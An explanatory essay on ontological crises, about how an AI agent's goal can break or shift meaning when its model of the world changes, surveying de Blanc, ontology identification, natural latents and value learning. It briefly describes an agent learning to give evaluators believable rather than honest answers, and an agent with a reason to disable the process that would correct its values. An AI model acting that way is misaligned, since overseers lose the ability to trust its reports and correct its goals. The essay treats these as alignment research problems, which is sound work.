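Here, Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The first term tests whether the old model can stand in for the new one. It translates a new state into old ones, predicts the result of the action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. (The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the observation terms, which make the matrix sizes incompatible. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

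In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping found in ten runs of a simple search. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, which de Blanc didn't consider.

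| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal still applies, and the agent goes to the right end. The other goal is ambiguous because old cell 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right, and these are different cells in the longer corridor. The mapping favours the second from the right, although nothing in the old goal shows that the designers meant that. The red cross in the mazes was ambiguous in the same way, because "red" and "cross" described the same object until a new situation in which they described different ones.

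The mapping also predicts poorly in the middle. In the new model, moving right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. After translation into the old model and back, the same move has only a 36% chance of leading to cell 4 and a 50% chance of leading to cell 5. The search found several local optima, so another run could have translated the goal differently.

Ignoring the names of states also makes some states impossible to tell apart. Suppose two states in the old model differ only in whether a distant stranger is happy, and this doesn't affect what the agent sees or can do. Swapping the two states leaves the model's structure unchanged, so a mapping that confuses happiness with misery scores as well as the correct one. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states and only when the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes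 too much computation for large models.

### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The companion page *ontology identification* explains why the obvious definition of diamond, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, isn't enough. Suppose programmers who know nothing of nuclear physics build an agent whose model treats carbon atoms as basic objects, and write a utility function that counts them. The agent then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The ontology identification problem is how to keep the agent pursuing the same things in the world when its representation changes like this.

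The agent may keep acting when its goal fails to apply. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9% and the old atomic physics 0.1%. One plan makes 1,000 diamonds, but only if nuclear physics is true, while another makes one diamond, but only if atomic physics is true. Nothing in a nuclear world counts as carbon under the old function, so the first plan has a value of 0 and the second a value of 0.001. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, which relies on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

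This could happen long before an agent makes discoveries in physics. According to *ontology identification*, the agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first, and that alone could break the link to its goal. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many problems of varying difficulty. One group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world, as happens in the corridor. Switching to a quantum model that contains no atoms is a more radical change.

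### Keep the old concepts for judging

An agent could use its new model for prediction and its old one for evaluation. People seem to do something like this. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai describes a robot that collects spare change and models the world as everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the inputs it requires. Dai suggests that people who learn physics avoid this problem because they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and inert matter, and add rules for consulting physics when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

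Dai doubts that this will always be enough. The everyday model doesn't make clear how to treat a person with a million running copies, or a group of minds that have merged. An agent confined to its old concepts can also go badly wrong. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer.

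That failure comes from restricting what the agent can believe, which the proposal doesn't require. A reply to Dai's essay points out that the world determines a person's everyday model in a specific way, so combining the process that produces the model with the process that judges it gives a judgement about the world itself. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* likewise argues against assuming that preferences must be a function of the world's physical configuration. But the combined process includes any errors made in producing the model. If a staged photograph causes the everyday model to include a happy stranger, the combined process rates the photograph favourably.

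### Translate the goal

The alternative is to restate the goal in the new concepts, as de Blanc does. A cautious agent could adopt the new version only once it gave the same answers as the old one in every familiar case. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to the way a new theory of astronomy still has to explain why the sun appears to rise. For a goal about diamonds, the obvious translation of "carbon atom" is "nucleus with six protons".

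However, agreement on familiar cases doesn't settle unfamiliar ones. Carbon-14 has six protons and bonds like ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. We can't use physics alone to decide whether a diamond made of it counts, because that depends on what the agent should value. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has implicitly decided how much chimpanzees matter.

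The agent could ask its programmers about such cases and translate the rest automatically. But it also has to recognise the programmers in its new model, which may contain only quantum fields. *Ontology identification* suggests that it might identify them by their causal role, as the agents that produced its code.

If the programmers question the agent, its answers could also be unreliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training an agent to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Even if every evaluation in training is correct, the agent may learn to give the answer its evaluators would believe rather than the one it believes itself, and these differ once the evaluators start making mistakes. The paper's proof assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables. If they don't, it isn't clear what an honest answer would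 be to a question about something the agent's model lacks.

Dai raises the more radical possibility that no translation is principled enough to accept, because evolution put human concepts together haphazardly. A commenter replies that the problem has too few constraints, which means many translations should be possible. This makes it more likely that some translation exists, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the possible translations.

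### Use concepts that any good model shares

Designers could avoid much of the translation problem by stating the goal in concepts that the new model is bound to contain. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds will converge on the same useful summaries of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that another's model contains a given concept.

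They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a bicycle is the same colour all over, and two patches of a photograph of it have nothing else in common. Either patch reveals the colour, and someone who already knows the colour learns nothing more about one patch by looking at the other. Any model that fully explains why the patches match must therefore contain the colour, whatever else it contains. Temperature plays the same role for separate portions of a gas in equilibrium.

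The converse also holds. The second agent could use X₁ as its hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or it could use X₂. X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine the first agent's concept for it to be a function of the hidden variable in both cases. Without further assumptions about the second agent, natural latents are therefore the only concepts with this guarantee. Both results also hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately.

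Two parts of the world may have no natural latent, and even where natural latents exist, the concepts people care about may not be among them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend on hidden variables in people's models of the world. People want strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. Some people may value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts a human model may predict the world badly, but an AI with a better model may lack the variables the person's values depend on. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables refer to in the world.

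Trees are more promising than ghosts, because examining one tree helps to predict others, and an AI with a very different model could notice the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words that refer to natural latents, but they concede that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Designers would also have to choose the right latent. Colour and shape could both be natural concepts in the mazes, so an agent guaranteed to have the concept "cross" could still pursue red.

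### Treat the stated goal as evidence

A goal could also be something the agent keeps trying to infer. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers an agent that learns what to value from labelled examples of outcomes. If its designers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the agent's first model of the world, the tool fails when that model changes. Soares suggests that the agent could instead keep the examples and reinterpret them whenever it finds a better model. After learning nuclear physics, for example, it would work out what the outcomes labelled "diamond" have in common in that model and attach the label to that. Soares considers this promising but thinks it needs new ideas before anyone could come close to formalising it.

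The examples may not contain enough information. If all the happy people in them are real, the agent can't learn from them whether mechanical dolls that imitate happiness are just as good. Discussion of *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* raised a similar question about where an understanding of human values would come from if a translation requires it and the examples cover only a narrow range of factual questions.

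As a partial answer, Soares suggests that the agent notice what the examples leave open and ask about it, or model its operators and infer what they meant. It could then work out that people care more about whether a happy-looking figure has a brain than about the wind nearby. But the agent's model of its operators can also change, from a simple set of preferences to living cells and eventually to quantum fields, and the agent has to keep finding the operators' preferences in it. Soares thinks the ability to infer what operators meant will be critical in the long run, but that immediate progress on it is hard.

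The agent must also remain willing to learn. If it currently values the dolls and can predict that more examples would change what it values, it has a reason to disable the learning process. Soares therefore wants designers to build an agent that rates such actions poorly, and notes that no complete proposal for doing so existed.

### Do trained agents face this crisis?

Trained agents mostly don't face this problem in de Blanc's form. Gradient descent adjusts their features and the weights on those features together, so they have no separate utility function written in terms of an old model. A value network also returns a number for any input, so its goal can change without becoming undefined, and it can't crash as Dai's robot did.

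Suppose a maze agent has one relevant feature, which is 1 for crosses and 0 for everything else, with an output weight of 2. The agent then learns new routes in mazes where every cross is red, and the feature gradually changes until it responds to anything red.

| Object | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 |
| Blue cross | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 2 |

The output weight and the error on the training mazes haven't changed, so the reward curve wouldn't reveal the problem. Training keeps features and weights consistent with each other only on the inputs it uses. This example is hypothetical, and Brown and Young's experiments don't test it.

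An ontological crisis in a trained agent would therefore look much like goal misgeneralisation. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong treats the two as ends of a scale. At the easy end, an agent has to decide whether a car in a new colour is still a car. At the other end, its whole ontology changes, and it may be unclear what it should do. The environment can cause the first problem without any change in the agent, but in the maze example, a change in the agent makes it attracted to a red diamond it used to ignore.

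Some trained systems come closer to de Blanc's case. If developers train a reward predictor on one network's features and then replace that network, the predictor can no longer map its inputs to the right rewards. Similarly, when developers update the model behind a language-model agent with a written goal, the goal's wording stays the same, but the new model may apply it to different things. This differs from goal drift, in which the words can keep their meaning but lose influence over what the agent does.

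### Rigid and fluid concepts

Designers may be unable to correct a goal that depends on the wrong concepts if the agent's concepts are rigid, but if they are fluid, later learning may change the meaning of a goal that was right. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), argues that the most capable agents can't avoid this second risk. On this view, pioneering science requires an openness to new concepts that also exposes an agent's values to change. An agent rigid enough to keep a fixed goal therefore couldn't do such science.

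That conclusion is too strong if an agent can predict with one set of concepts and evaluate with another, as Dai thinks people do. Keeping both sets reduces the conflict, but the agent has to maintain the connection between them as its new concepts develop. Its goal also stays defined in the old concepts, which designers don't want if those concepts are wrong.

Designers could instead let the concepts change and check the goal against stored examples after each round of training. A single maze with a red diamond and a blue cross would reveal the change shown in the table, and training on that maze would also penalize the change. But such examples cover only the distinctions that someone thought to include, and they protect whatever goal their labels describe. If the designers had mistakenly labelled red diamonds as successes, the examples would help preserve that mistake.
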